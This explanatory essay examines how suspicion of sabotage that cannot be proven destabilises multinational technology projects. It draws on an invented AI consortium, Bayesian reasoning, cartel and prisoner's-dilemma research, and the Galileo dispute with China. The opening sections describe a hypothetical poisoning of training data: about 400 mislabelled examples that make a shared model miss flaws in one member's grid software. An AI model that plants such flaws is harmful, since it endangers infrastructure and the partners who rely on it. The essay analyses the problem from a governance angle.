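# How unprovable suspicion of sabotage breaks joint technology projects

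## What it means to suspect sabotage that no one can prove

States that build a technology together sometimes suspect a partner of damaging it on purpose, and often no evidence settles the matter. The suspicion itself does harm. Partners hold back data, call their staff home or leave, and may do so even when nobody sabotaged anything. The problem would be serious for a consortium in artificial intelligence (AI). A consortium is a project in which several states jointly pay for, staff and govern the building of one technology, here chiefly an AI model. Sabotage here means deliberate harm to the joint project by a member or its staff. An attack by an outsider is a different problem, although the two can look the same in the first days.

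### An invented case

Consider an invented case in which four states train an AI model together. Each pays a quarter of the cost and sends engineers to a shared data centre, and Member B supplies most of the code the model learns from. Late in the training, testers find that the model is good at spotting security flaws in software, except in the software that runs Member A's electricity grid, where it repeatedly misses one kind of flaw. Engineers trace the gap to about 400 training examples, all from Member B's share of the data, in which flawed code is labelled as sound.

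Member A calls this tampering, which means covertly altering a shared system to serve one member or harm others. Member B replies that its contractor's automatic labelling tool made a mistake, and that the tool did worst on the grid software because it had been trained on so little of it.

The engineers delete the 400 examples and retrain, and the gap closes. This improves the model but doesn't help settle the dispute, because the gap would have closed whether the examples were sabotage or an accident.

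During training, engineers save copies of the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. By comparing these copies, called checkpoints, the consortium could work out roughly when the gap opened, and so which batch of data went in that week. But it could not tell from the weights why anyone had added that data.

### Three questions inside one accusation

Member A's charge rolls three questions into one. Did something happen? Was it deliberate? Who did it?

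At first the gap was only an anomaly, an observed fault or odd behaviour whose cause is not yet known. Testers can usually run the test again, rule out a fluke and, with luck, find the data responsible, as the engineers did here.

It is harder to tell whether the errors were deliberate. The strongest evidence against Member B is that the errors cluster on one rival's power grid, but a labelling tool with little exposure to the grid software would produce the same cluster.

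Attribution means establishing who caused an event, which is separate from establishing that it happened. Even if someone planted the examples, the culprit might be Member B's government, an employee with a grudge, the contractor, an intruder on Member B's servers, or another member that wanted A and B to fall out. Member B's ministers may not even know what one of their own agencies did.

Member B's government is guilty only if the mislabelled examples caused the gap, someone planted them, and the government was behind it. The probability of guilt is therefore the product of three probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps being true. If these were, for illustration, 95%, 60% and 70%, each step would be more likely than not, but the probability of guilt would be 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 40%, so the accusation would more likely be false than true. A minister who hears three briefings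 that each end in "probably" can easily conclude that the government is probably guilty.

A consortium's response to, say, a 40% chance that a member is guilty depends on its rules. The standard of proof is how probable a claim must be before a body may act on it. A 40% chance is too low if the members may expel one of their number only when guilt is more likely than not, but it is high enough to suspend a member's access if the rules require only a one-in-four chance. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence settles nothing. On the same evidence, Member B stays if Member A has to prove its charge, but must leave if Member B has to clear itself.

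### Stuck in both directions

Sabotage is hard for the accuser to prove because the accused holds the best evidence. Member B has the contractor's logs, the drafts of the labels and access to the staff who wrote them. Member A may have evidence of its own, such as an intercepted message, but showing it would reveal how Member A intercepts messages, and the other members have no reason to trust an intercept they haven't seen.

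The accused is worse off in one respect, because it has to show that something did not happen. If Member B opens its logs, Member A can answer that a competent saboteur would have cleaned them. If Member B brings in the contractor, Member A can answer that the contractor was told what to say. A careful person could reasonably raise both objections.

The same difficulty has already come up between the United States and China, outside any joint project. In 2026 the American company OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous software agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked what would happen if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way. He said it was unclear how either government "would assure the other a deliberate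 attack was not underway". The intrusion in his example does come from one of the two countries, but that country's government is innocent. A hotline would let the government deny the charge quickly, but would not make the denial more believable.

### Suspecting an act and suspecting an intention

The suspicion discussed so far is of an act. Partners also suspect one another of intentions, and what could count as evidence depends on which they suspect.

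A partner's intentions are harder to verify than its past acts, which may have left logs, bad data or a witness. If the fear is that a partner will later misuse what it gets from the project, for instance by taking a copy of the weights home and using it for cyberattacks, there is nothing to find yet. Even knowing exactly what the partner thinks now would not settle the question, because it may sincerely promise restraint and still break the promise after a change of government.

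In September 2026, David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, voiced a suspicion about China's intentions. He argued that China could not be held to any commitment on AI because "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He was speaking about promises that China might make and then break, so there was no incident to investigate. The same article reports that Washington accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems. That accusation concerns acts, for which records could exist. Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, expressed a fear about future use when he warned that people with "ulterior motives" could turn American models against China's critical infrastructure.

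Well-known disputes in joint projects involve both suspicion about past acts and worry about future ones. Europe's unease about China as a partner in Galileo, its satellite-navigation system, had much to do with what China might later do with the technology. The hole that a crew found in a docked Soyuz spacecraft in 2018 raised the question of whether somebody had drilled it on purpose. Applying a lesson from one case to the other needs justification, because an investigator can look into who drilled a hole but can't examine what a partner will do in the next decade. Limiting a partner's access reduces what it could do later but doesn't help explain a fault that has already occurred.

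In practice, the two suspicions also reinforce each other. Someone who already believes that Member B means harm will read the 400 examples as confirmation, think even worse of Member B's plans, and find the next fault more suspicious still. This is partly sound reasoning, since motive is evidence. But it is easy to count the same fact twice, first as proof of the act and then as proof of the intention that made the act seem likely.

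### Proposals and talks in late 2026

The United States and China have not announced any arrangement that comes close to building a model together. No consortium of rival states appears to be training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), though a lack of announcements is weak evidence that no secret programme exists. There are only a few proposals and a set of talks.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four institutions that could grow out of one another:

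- national rules for the largest training runs;
- an International AI Agency to harmonise and monitor those rules, on the pattern of the International Atomic Energy Agency;
- a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only states with certified rules could import the most advanced chips;
- a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership, which would carry out the frontier training runs itself.

The last of these is a consortium in the full sense, proposed partly for financial reasons. Belfield estimated that if the trends of 2024 continued, a training run in 2030 could draw 5 gigawatts of power and need cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, more than almost any company could afford. A joint project could also be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a single company or state. The plan has five phases, from an agreement on a pilot project to "agreements with adversaries",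 so the early members would be allies and rivals would join only at the end. That order reduces suspicion but doesn't remove it, because allies also spy on one another. Every member's staff would be insiders, and Belfield noted that no AI company in 2024 met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level at which a company could probably stop insider threats.

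Other writers have called for a "CERN for AI", named after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund and govern together. By contrast, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what the US government would need for a national project, in which it took direct control of developing human-level AI. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's leaders to plan for sabotage by hostile states as the work nears completion, and a special division to prepare responses to the theft of the model's weights. In her scenario the hostile state is outside the project, but in a consortium it may be a member whose staff already have access to the project's offices and computer systems.

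China and the United States have each gathered partners in an international AI grouping, and the Associated Press describes neither grouping as a training project. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 to promote global AI governance, with 29 founding members including Russia and Pakistan. The US-led Pax Silica, formed in 2025, works on AI supply chains with countries such as Japan, the United Kingdom and Australia.

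There is now some talk between the two camps. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI, during trade consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington the same week, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also expected the two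 sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. No written statement released after the talks mentions the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The promise is about future conduct and came with no means of checking it, which is just the situation Sacks complained of.

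UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the dialogue itself. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Chinese opinion piece of 24 November, described that round as still to come. It is unconfirmed whether the delegations met on the 27th, so the September round is the latest that can be dated with confidence.

None of these mechanisms deals with attribution. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to Chinese state media, listed three topics for November: how to classify risks, which incidents to report and how fast, and how to bring in more countries. These cover whether something happened and who should be told, and even those questions are unsettled. Stephen Wu, an investment-fund founder quoted by The Straits Times, wondered whether the text defines an "incident" at all, and whether a stolen model or a market crash would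 qualify.

Some analysts would keep cooperation narrow. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), argue that the United States can gain from working with China on safety without trusting it or sharing frontier models with it. This approach avoids the problem of the 400 examples because there is no shared model to tamper with, but it also gives up whatever a shared model was supposed to achieve.

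### Five answers

Members of a joint project who fall out over an anomaly have five main options. They can exclude the partner they distrust, or never let it join, on the grounds that no later test will make it safe. They can inspect the data, the weights and the premises, and use the results to judge how much suspicion is reasonable. They can ask the partner for reassurance in the form of an action that a state with bad intentions would be unwilling to take. They can hand the question to an independent investigator who has the power to name those responsible. Or they can repair the fault, tighten the procedures and carry on without ever finding out whether it was sabotage.

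## Why an innocent partner cannot clear itself

The consortium could forget all five options if Member B were able to prove that it had done nothing. Usually it can't, and a short calculation shows why. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence comes in, and it is simplest in odds. A 5% probability of sabotage is the same as odds of 1:19, one chance of guilt against nineteen of innocence. The rule is then a single multiplication:

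odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if there was sabotage than if there was none. A ratio of 3 triples the odds of sabotage, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Much of what an accused partner can offer in its defence has a ratio close to 1.

### From 5% to 13.6%, and part of the way back

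In a simplified version of the dispute, with illustrative figures, Member A enters the project thinking there is a 5% chance that Member B is a saboteur. A fault then appears. The probability of such a fault is 0.9 if Member B is a saboteur. It is still 0.3 if Member B is honest, because large software projects often go wrong without sabotage. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3, or 3, so the odds of sabotage rise from 1:19 to 3:19, and the probability rises from 5% to 3/22, or about 13.6%.

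Member B is still six times more likely to be innocent than guilty, and it offers to take any test Member A can think of. Suppose the tests never raise a false alarm, so an honest partner always passes, but half of possible sabotage is invisible to every test, perhaps because nobody knows how to read the form it takes in the weights. A saboteur then has a 0.5 chance of passing everything. A clean record therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, which halves the odds of guilt to 1.5:19, a probability of 7.3%.

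That 7.3% is the residual suspicion, the probability of sabotage that remains after Member B has passed every available test. Taking more tests won't lower it. The table shows how suspicion falls if each test catches 80% of the sabotage that tests can detect.

| Tests passed | Chance that a saboteur passes them all | Probability that Member B is a saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 13.6% |
| 1 | 60% | 8.7% |
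| 2 | 52% | 7.6% |
| 3 | 50.4% | 7.4% |
| Many more | close to 50% | close to 7.3% |

Most of the reassurance comes from the first test, because tests with a shared blind spot all miss the same thing, as ten auditors would if they all read the same doctored accounts. If each test instead had an independent 50% chance of catching any saboteur, ten passes would cut the probability of sabotage to about 1 in 6,500.

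Real tests sometimes raise false alarms, which makes Member B's position worse. If each test has a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest partner that takes 50 tests has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. Member A learns almost nothing from the fiftieth pass, but Member B still runs a 1% risk of a false alarm by agreeing to that test.

Member B's leaders may be quite sure that they are innocent, but they can't make Member A equally sure. A saboteur could offer the same denials and tidy logs, so this evidence barely changes the odds that B is guilty. An act would shift those odds if a saboteur had too much to lose by taking it, which is the idea behind Andrew Kydd's model of reassurance.

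### The leaving threshold

Whether 7.3% is a lot depends on the stakes. Let *B* be what Member A gains by staying with an honest partner instead of leaving, and let *L* be what it loses by staying with a saboteur instead of leaving. If *p* is the probability of sabotage, then staying is better than leaving by

(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*

This is zero when *p* equals *B*/(*B* + *L*), which is the leaving threshold. If the probability of sabotage is above that threshold, a member does better to leave than to stay.

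Suppose, again for illustration, that *B* is 3 and *L* is 47, in billions of dollars. The threshold is then 3/50, or 6%. When suspicion was at its initial 5%, staying was worth $0.5 billion more than leaving, so Member A was right to join. At 7.3%, staying is worth about $0.66 billion less than leaving. Member A should now leave, even though its partner has passed every test and is 92.7% likely to be innocent.

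If 100 of 2,000 such projects had a saboteur, the fault would appear in 90 of those 100 and in 570 of the 1,900 honest ones. The tests would expose 45 of the saboteurs, leaving 615 projects with a fault and a clean test record. Member A would quit all 615, even though nobody had done anything wrong in 570 of them.

Leaving still makes sense for Member A. Across the 615 projects, it avoids losses of 45 × 47, or 2,115, and gives up gains of 570 × 3, or 1,710. But if each honest partner also loses 3 when a project ends, the honest parties together give up 3,420 to avoid losing 2,115. So the honest members as a group can end up worse off even when every member applies the threshold correctly.

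The example depends on Member A starting close to its threshold for leaving. It joined with a suspicion of 5% and a threshold of 6%, so any unresolved evidence with a combined likelihood ratio above about 1.2 was enough to make it leave. If the project had been worth 20 to A instead of 3, the threshold would have been about 30% and A would have stayed despite the fault. Tests that could catch 60% of possible sabotage instead of 50% would also have kept A in, but only just, with a residual suspicion of 5.9%. Quarantining a suspect checkpoint, or letting a member continue separately from its own copy of the work (a fork), would change *B* and *L* and so move the threshold.

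### Punishment when everyone knows that nobody cheated

So far Member A has made a single decision, but partners in a real project deal with one another for years, and the prospect of future cooperation gives each of them a reason to behave. Economists study this with repeated games, in which the same players meet repeatedly and can respond to what happened earlier. Under imperfect monitoring, players can't see what the others did. They see only a signal that depends partly on those actions and partly on luck, much as consortium members see a fault but not its cause.

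*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) works out how this affects a cartel. The firms agree to limit production to keep the price high, but each is tempted to sell a little extra, and none can see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls if a firm overproduces but also when demand happens to be weak. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) call this the "classical monitoring setting".

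The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all give up their restraint for a fixed number of periods, each producing whatever is most profitable given what the others produce. Then they go back to holding production down. In slightly simplified notation, the value of membership to a firm is

*V* = *D*/(1 − *β*) + (*N* − *D*)/(1 − *β* + (*β* − *β*^*T*) × *F*)

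Here *N* is the firm's expected profit in a normal period and *D* its expected profit in a price war. The discount factor *β* is what a dollar of next period's profit is worth today, *F* is the chance that a normal period ends with the price below the trigger, and a price war lasts *T* − 1 periods. The first term is what the firm would earn if the price war never ended. The second is the extra profit from cooperating, which shrinks as price wars become more frequent or longer. A firm that overproduces raises its *N* but also raises *F*. The agreement is stable if, at the agreed level of production, the gain from producing slightly more equals the expected cost of making a price war more likely.

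Green and Porter write that when that condition holds, "no firm ever defects from the cartel". The firms know one another's costs and can work out that nobody gains from cheating. When the price collapses, they know that demand was weak, but they start the price war anyway.

The firms have a good reason to start a price war even when they believe everyone is innocent. If they waived it whenever they believed this, they would always waive it, because they would always believe it. Overproducing would then carry no risk, so restraint would stop paying and the firms would no longer be innocent. They have to punish bad luck because they can't tell it from cheating by looking at the price.

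These price wars can be costly. Green and Porter give the example of an industry with weekly prices, a 2.5% chance each week that the price falls below the trigger, and price wars that last ten weeks. A price war starts about once a year, and by their formula the industry spends 20% of its weeks in one. They add that these figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

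Member A left in the earlier example because it thought sabotage too likely, but in the cartel cooperation stops even though nobody suspects anybody. A consortium might likewise have a rule that suspends the sharing of weights for six months after any serious unexplained fault. Members could have good reason to enforce it even if they were all convinced that the fault was an accident, and an honest member's good reputation would not exempt it. If the members could see what each of them had done, they could exempt honest members and penalise only real offences.

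The cartel's breakdowns are at least temporary. Green and Porter showed that a sudden price war, which economists had usually read as a sign that a cartel was failing, could help keep the cartel going. Suspending a joint project until a fixed date could likewise help keep the project going. But a state that has left a consortium, brought its engineers home and started a rival project may never come back.

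Green and Porter called their assumptions "quite restrictive", and some fit a consortium badly. They assumed a stable industry, which AI is not. They also assumed that firms can change only how much they produce, so they cannot punish a suspect alone. A consortium can, by cutting off one member's access. This spares the other members, but when the signal is as ambiguous as a price drop, the member cut off may be innocent and would then bear all the harm of the mistake.

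### Leniency in the laboratory

The cartel model shows that punishing after a bad signal can sustain cooperation, but not that people should punish after the first one. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied what people do in practice and what it earns them. They recruited 384 people at Harvard to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which defecting earns a player more in any single round, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperating meant giving up 2 points so that the partner received 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times as many, depending on the session.

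After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, so a game lasted about eight rounds on average, and players then moved on to a new partner. In the main sessions, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players knew this and learned when their own moves had been reversed, but they never learned whether a partner's defection was deliberate. Further sessions, at the highest ratio of benefit to cost, had an error rate of 1/16 or zero.

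Fudenberg and colleagues measured two kinds of patience. Leniency means continuing to cooperate after a partner's first defection. Forgiveness means going back to cooperation after having punished. These are the results from the last four games of each session:

| Benefit ÷ cost | Error rate | Cooperation, all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | 17% or 29% | 15% |
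| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | none | 78% | 42% | 19% |

(The paper gives two different figures for leniency at the lowest ratio, 17% in its text and 29% in a table.)

Players were more lenient when an innocent explanation was available. They let a first defection pass 42% of the time in games without errors and 66% or 77% of the time in games with them. Many players in the games with errors said afterwards that they had put the first defection down to chance. An error rate of 1/16 did not visibly reduce cooperation, but a rate of 1/8 reduced it sharply.

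Leniency also raised scores when cooperation was worth enough. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which strategies people were using and simulated how each would do against that mix. At a ratio of 4, the best strategy in use was to defect only after the partner had defected twice in a row. It earned an expected 29.7 points per game, compared with 24.0 for Grim, which cooperates until the first defection and then never again, and 21.0 for constant defection. At a ratio of 2, the best strategy in use was to defect permanently after two consecutive rounds with a defection. At 1.5, constant defection did best. It is also the only equilibrium at that ratio, meaning the only pattern of play in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

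FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one repeat of the experiment, by Camerer and others in 2016, which succeeded.

Expelling a member for good after one unexplained fault is a version of Grim. The earlier example gives a rough idea of the effect of waiting for a second fault. If faults occur independently, the second raises the probability of sabotage from 13.6% to 32%. Leaving after the second fault instead of the first reduces the share of honest projects broken up from 30% to 9%, while the share of saboteurs caught falls only from 90% to 81%. That is a very good trade-off if the consortium can survive whatever the saboteur does in the meantime.

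An innocent partner could clear itself in the laboratory, where, at a ratio of 4, a player whose partner defected lost 2 points in that round and a round of mutual cooperation earned 6. In the example with a threshold of 6%, the loss from staying with a saboteur is nearly 16 times the gain from staying with an honest partner. A member facing that loss can't risk waiting for a second fault, so the experiment supports leniency only for harms that a project can absorb and repair.

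Lenient players are also open to exploitation. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a player who defected in the first round and was lenient after that would have earned 0.2% more than anyone did at a ratio of 4. They did not detect this strategy in their sample, but their players were volunteers earning about $22 for a 90-minute session, and an intelligence service has more time to learn how many faults its partners will overlook.

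The researchers estimated that 23% of players defected constantly even at a ratio of 4, where that strategy did badly. Many of these players had hardly ever tried cooperating, so they had little chance to learn that it worked better. A state that leaves at the first fault has the same problem, because it never sees how the partnership would have gone and can go on believing that leaving saved it from harm.

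### Whether talking helps

Since players can't tell errors from intentions, an obvious remedy is to let them explain. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) ran a noisy game in which players could announce the move they intended. Most messages were honest, although most players lied at least occasionally. Communication raised cooperation when the returns to cooperating were high and lowered it when the returns were low. The researchers concluded that talk helps only where players already have a selfish reason to cooperate. On a conference poster, they also cite work from 2015 in which cooperation rose when players could see one another's actual intentions.

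On that evidence, a hotline between Members A and B would be useful if both badly want the project to continue. If one is already close to leaving, its partner's assurances may be worth very little.

### What the models take for granted

States start with different priors, meaning different probabilities of sabotage before any evidence comes in. In models of this kind, players usually share a prior, so they disagree only because they have seen different evidence. The fault and the clean tests from the earlier example would raise one member's suspicion from 1% to 1.5% and another's from 20% to 27%. With a threshold of 6%, the first member stays and the second leaves, though neither has reasoned incorrectly.

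The members may also disagree about the likelihoods. If honest projects produced this kind of fault 60% of the time instead of 30%, the residual suspicion would be 3.8% and Member A would stay. The assumption that half of all sabotage is invisible is even less certain, because nobody can count the cases that every test missed.

The threshold also requires known payoffs, and a small doubt about them can do a lot of damage. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, modelled two countries that are slightly unsure which game they are playing, because each gets its own slightly inaccurate reading of military technology. If the technology favours attack, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it favours defence, they are in a stag hunt, where each does best by cooperating as long as the other does too.

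A country with a bad enough reading is certain it faces a prisoner's dilemma, so it defects. A country with a slightly better reading knows the other may well have a worse one and therefore defect, so it defects too. The same reasoning applies to each slightly better reading in turn. In the only equilibrium nobody cooperates, however good the readings are and even if each country is certain that the other would return its cooperation. The argument also requires that cooperating alone be bad enough for a roughly even chance of it to deter a country.

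Acharya and Ramsay offer the endless layers of what each government thinks the other thinks as a metaphor for leaders' fears about how others see them, since real governments don't reason that way. In a consortium, Member A might trust Member B but suspect that B is preparing to leave because B doubts A. In their model, talking often doesn't help. If only one country may speak, and it has a limited set of messages, talking doesn't change the outcome at all. The laboratory result was more hopeful, because talking did help when the rewards for cooperating were high.

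Two recent analyses of AI rivalry between the United States and China also depend on assumptions about payoffs, though neither is about a joint project. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, Root (2026) starts with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and finds that the two countries sabotage each other, although both would grow faster by cooperating. Repeating the game makes matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible once Root adds accumulating risks that threaten both sides, such as misuse of the technology or loss of control over it. Martin and Kelly (2026), however, argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is already the rational choice for each country. If analysts can disagree this much about the payoffs of the best-known rivalry in AI, the members of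 a consortium are unlikely to agree on *B* and *L*, and each will have a leaving threshold that the others can only guess.

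## The case for exclusion: China, Galileo and BeiDou

The simplest way to prevent a dispute like the one between Members A and B is never to admit B. The argument for excluding a rival is that nobody can verify how it intends to use the technology, and that the harm would be grave if its intentions were hostile. Anyone who accepts both claims will have a very low leaving threshold, and can refuse the rival without thinking it is probably hostile.

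The argument for exclusion is stronger before a state joins than after. A consortium can expel a member, but it can't make that member's engineers forget what they have learned, and it can't be sure of recovering every copy of the weights. Refusing entry avoids both problems. It also requires no accusation, so nobody has to argue over evidence or name a culprit. A state whose suspicion starts close to its threshold, as Member A's did, can foresee that the first serious fault will drive it out, so it may save everyone a lot of money by not joining.

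David Sacks applied this kind of reasoning to AI in September 2026, when he argued against slowing American development in return for Chinese promises. He complained that with China "we don't have trust and we can't verify". The Associated Press reports that he contrasted China with the Soviet Union during the Cold War and said it would be foolish to "just hand the whole ball game to China". In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said China would "race ahead" if the United States paused. His reasoning applies with more force to a joint project, because a hostile member gains the technology itself, while a country that breaks a promise to slow down gains only time.

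Sacks doesn't oppose all dealings with China. In a May 2026 interview, Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*, he said exploring common interests was worthwhile, though he expected the results to be "a little bit limited". He also cited the 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to keep AI away from nuclear weapons systems as a success. That promise is also hard to verify, so he seems to object to unverifiable promises when they could make the United States lose its lead.

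Europe faced a similar choice in the 2000s over Galileo, its satellite-navigation system. It invited China to join the project but then kept it out of the body that would control the finished system. The suspicion was that China would use Galileo for military purposes and take the technology home, though nobody accused it of sabotaging the system.

### What the 2003 agreement gave China

Europe wanted an alternative to GPS, which the US Department of Defense operates. *E.U.-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System* (Matias, 2007) traces this wish partly to the Kosovo war, when European forces depended entirely on the American system. The European Union (EU) also wanted customers for Galileo, and China was an enormous market.

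The two sides signed a cooperation agreement in Beijing on 30 October 2003. Loyola de Palacio, the European Commission's vice-president for transport and energy, said it opened the way for a Chinese stake of "some €200 million", according to Times Higher Education's *GALILEO*. DW's *China Signs On As Galileo Investor* (2003) put the stake at €230 million, and Matias put it at at least that much. The agreement, printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Co-operation Agreement on a Civil Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS)* (2007), gives no figure and leaves the amount to a separate deal.

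China did pay to join Galileo, as later commentators often wrote, but it put much less than the headline figure into the project's shared funds. In October 2004 its National Remote Sensing Centre joined the Galileo Joint Undertaking, the body that managed the development phase. The European Court of Auditors' *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009) records a Chinese payment of €5 million into that body's capital, which is 2.5% of the sum de Palacio announced. The rest of the pledge was to pay China's own companies for work under contracts with the European Space Agency (ESA), and not all of that money materialised.

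The agreement covered research, manufacturing, training, market development and radio frequencies. It did not give China access to the Public Regulated Service (PRS), an encrypted signal for governments, emergency services and armed forces that is meant to keep working even if an enemy jams Galileo's other signals. Cooperation on the PRS, or on Galileo's security features and critical controls, would need a separate agreement. China was also not promised a seat on the Supervisory Authority, the body that would run the finished system, which the EU did not create until July 2004. So Europe partly excluded China from the start, sharing the civilian parts of Galileo but not the most sensitive ones.

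The agreement may never have taken legal effect. The British government marked it "not in force" in August 2007. The entry *Cooperation Agreement on a Civil Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS)* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, shows signatures but no ratification by China, the EU or France, although Ireland ratified as late as 2012.

The United States had objected to Galileo before China was involved. In 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote to the NATO countries that Galileo could interfere with military operations that relied on GPS. Matias sets out the new objections that followed China's entry. Europe would be helping to modernise China's army and arguably undermining its own arms embargo, imposed after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. Chinese forces might also use European satellites to navigate in a war over Taiwan.

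EU officials replied that China's army would have no access to the most accurate signal, because it was encrypted. This addressed the fear that China would use Galileo in a war, but not the fear that Chinese engineers would learn to build a similar system. Matias thought it was almost impossible to prevent them from learning this.

### The seat China did not get

The Supervisory Authority was due to take over Galileo in 2007 and would have at least some oversight of the PRS. A seat on it would therefore have brought China close to the PRS, which the 2003 agreement had withheld.

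European transport ministers discussed China's role on 9 June 2006. One European official told SpaceNews, "we cannot let them join the Supervisory Authority", and added that there was agreement on that much. China, like India, had also asked for the right to use the PRS.

By then European officials had a new reason for doubt. China already had a small navigation system, BeiDou, with three satellites. In the weeks before the meeting, Chinese officials had told their European counterparts that they would expand it into a global system called Compass, or BeiDou-2, and that its encrypted military signal might use the same frequencies as the PRS and the future GPS military signal. Rainer Grohe, who ran the Joint Undertaking, asked for an explanation and was told that Compass would not affect China's role in Galileo because Compass was military and Galileo commercial. A partner would have given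 that answer whether its intentions were good or bad.

Meanwhile the plan for private companies to pay at least two-thirds of the cost of deploying Galileo's satellites was failing. Negotiations stalled in early 2007, and later that year the EU decided to pay for the whole deployment from its own budget. The estimated cost of the system through the end of deployment had risen from €3.3 billion, of which taxpayers were to pay €1.8 billion, to €5.6 billion, all of it public money. The European Court of Auditors blamed poor preparation, unclear leadership and governments that delayed decisions in order to protect their national industries.

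The Joint Undertaking had closed at the end of 2006, which ended China's membership of the only Galileo body it had joined. Israel, which had paid €4 million into the capital, lost its place in the same way. The auditors found that the closure damaged relations with both countries' organisations because there were problems transferring their agreements to the Supervisory Authority. Talks with possible partners such as Brazil, Canada and Australia also stopped. Worry about Chinese soldiers and spies would not by itself explain why Europe let its partnership with Israel and its talks with Canada suffer.

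In 2012, Inside GNSS's *Brussels View* gave both security concerns and the collapse of private financing as reasons for China's loss of influence. The reorganisation explains why the body China had joined disappeared. Security concerns explain why China was unlikely to get a seat on its successor, since officials were already describing China's exclusion as agreed in June 2006, months before the financing collapsed. Public funding then reduced Europe's need for outside investors, which would have made it more willing to exclude China even if its suspicion had stayed the same.

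### Why the overlapping signals mattered

A navigation receiver works out its position from faint radio signals, and a jammer drowns them out by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. In a war, an army would like to jam every navigation signal in the area except its own encrypted one.

SpaceNews reported in March 2009 that Europe and China were each trying to protect their ability to jam the other's signal without jamming their own. If China's military signal used different frequencies from the PRS, European forces could jam it and still navigate. If the two signals shared frequencies, jamming China's signal would also jam Europe's receivers. China would have the same problem if it tried to jam the PRS.

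In peacetime both signals would work normally. Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo* describes an agreement between Europe and the United States on a different band, which Galileo shares with GPS. It allowed the overlap to worsen the signal-to-noise ratio by at most 0.1 decibels, or about 2%, for the worst-affected user. The Space Review's *Galileo and the Chinese*, an opinion piece from the time of the dispute, claimed that China's choice of frequency left the PRS "pretty much useless for military purposes" without Chinese permission. That was an exaggeration, because European forces could still have navigated with the PRS, though they could not have denied an enemy the Chinese signal at the same time.

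Europe had been on the other side of the same argument during Galileo's design, when some of the project's backers wanted to put the PRS on top of the American military signal. The United States threatened to end all cooperation on satellite navigation, according to SpaceNews, and Europe moved the PRS under a June 2004 agreement. The Christian Science Monitor's *China asserts itself in GPS turf war* adds that American offers of technical help with Galileo had made the decision easier.

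Europe had much less to threaten China with. By the time serious talks began, it had already withdrawn much of the cooperation it might have offered to continue. Supporters of exclusion can easily overlook this loss of leverage, because it only becomes visible when the excluded country has something the others want. Europe could have moved the PRS again, but the American official who coordinated navigation policy warned that this would almost certainly mean reopening the 2004 agreement.

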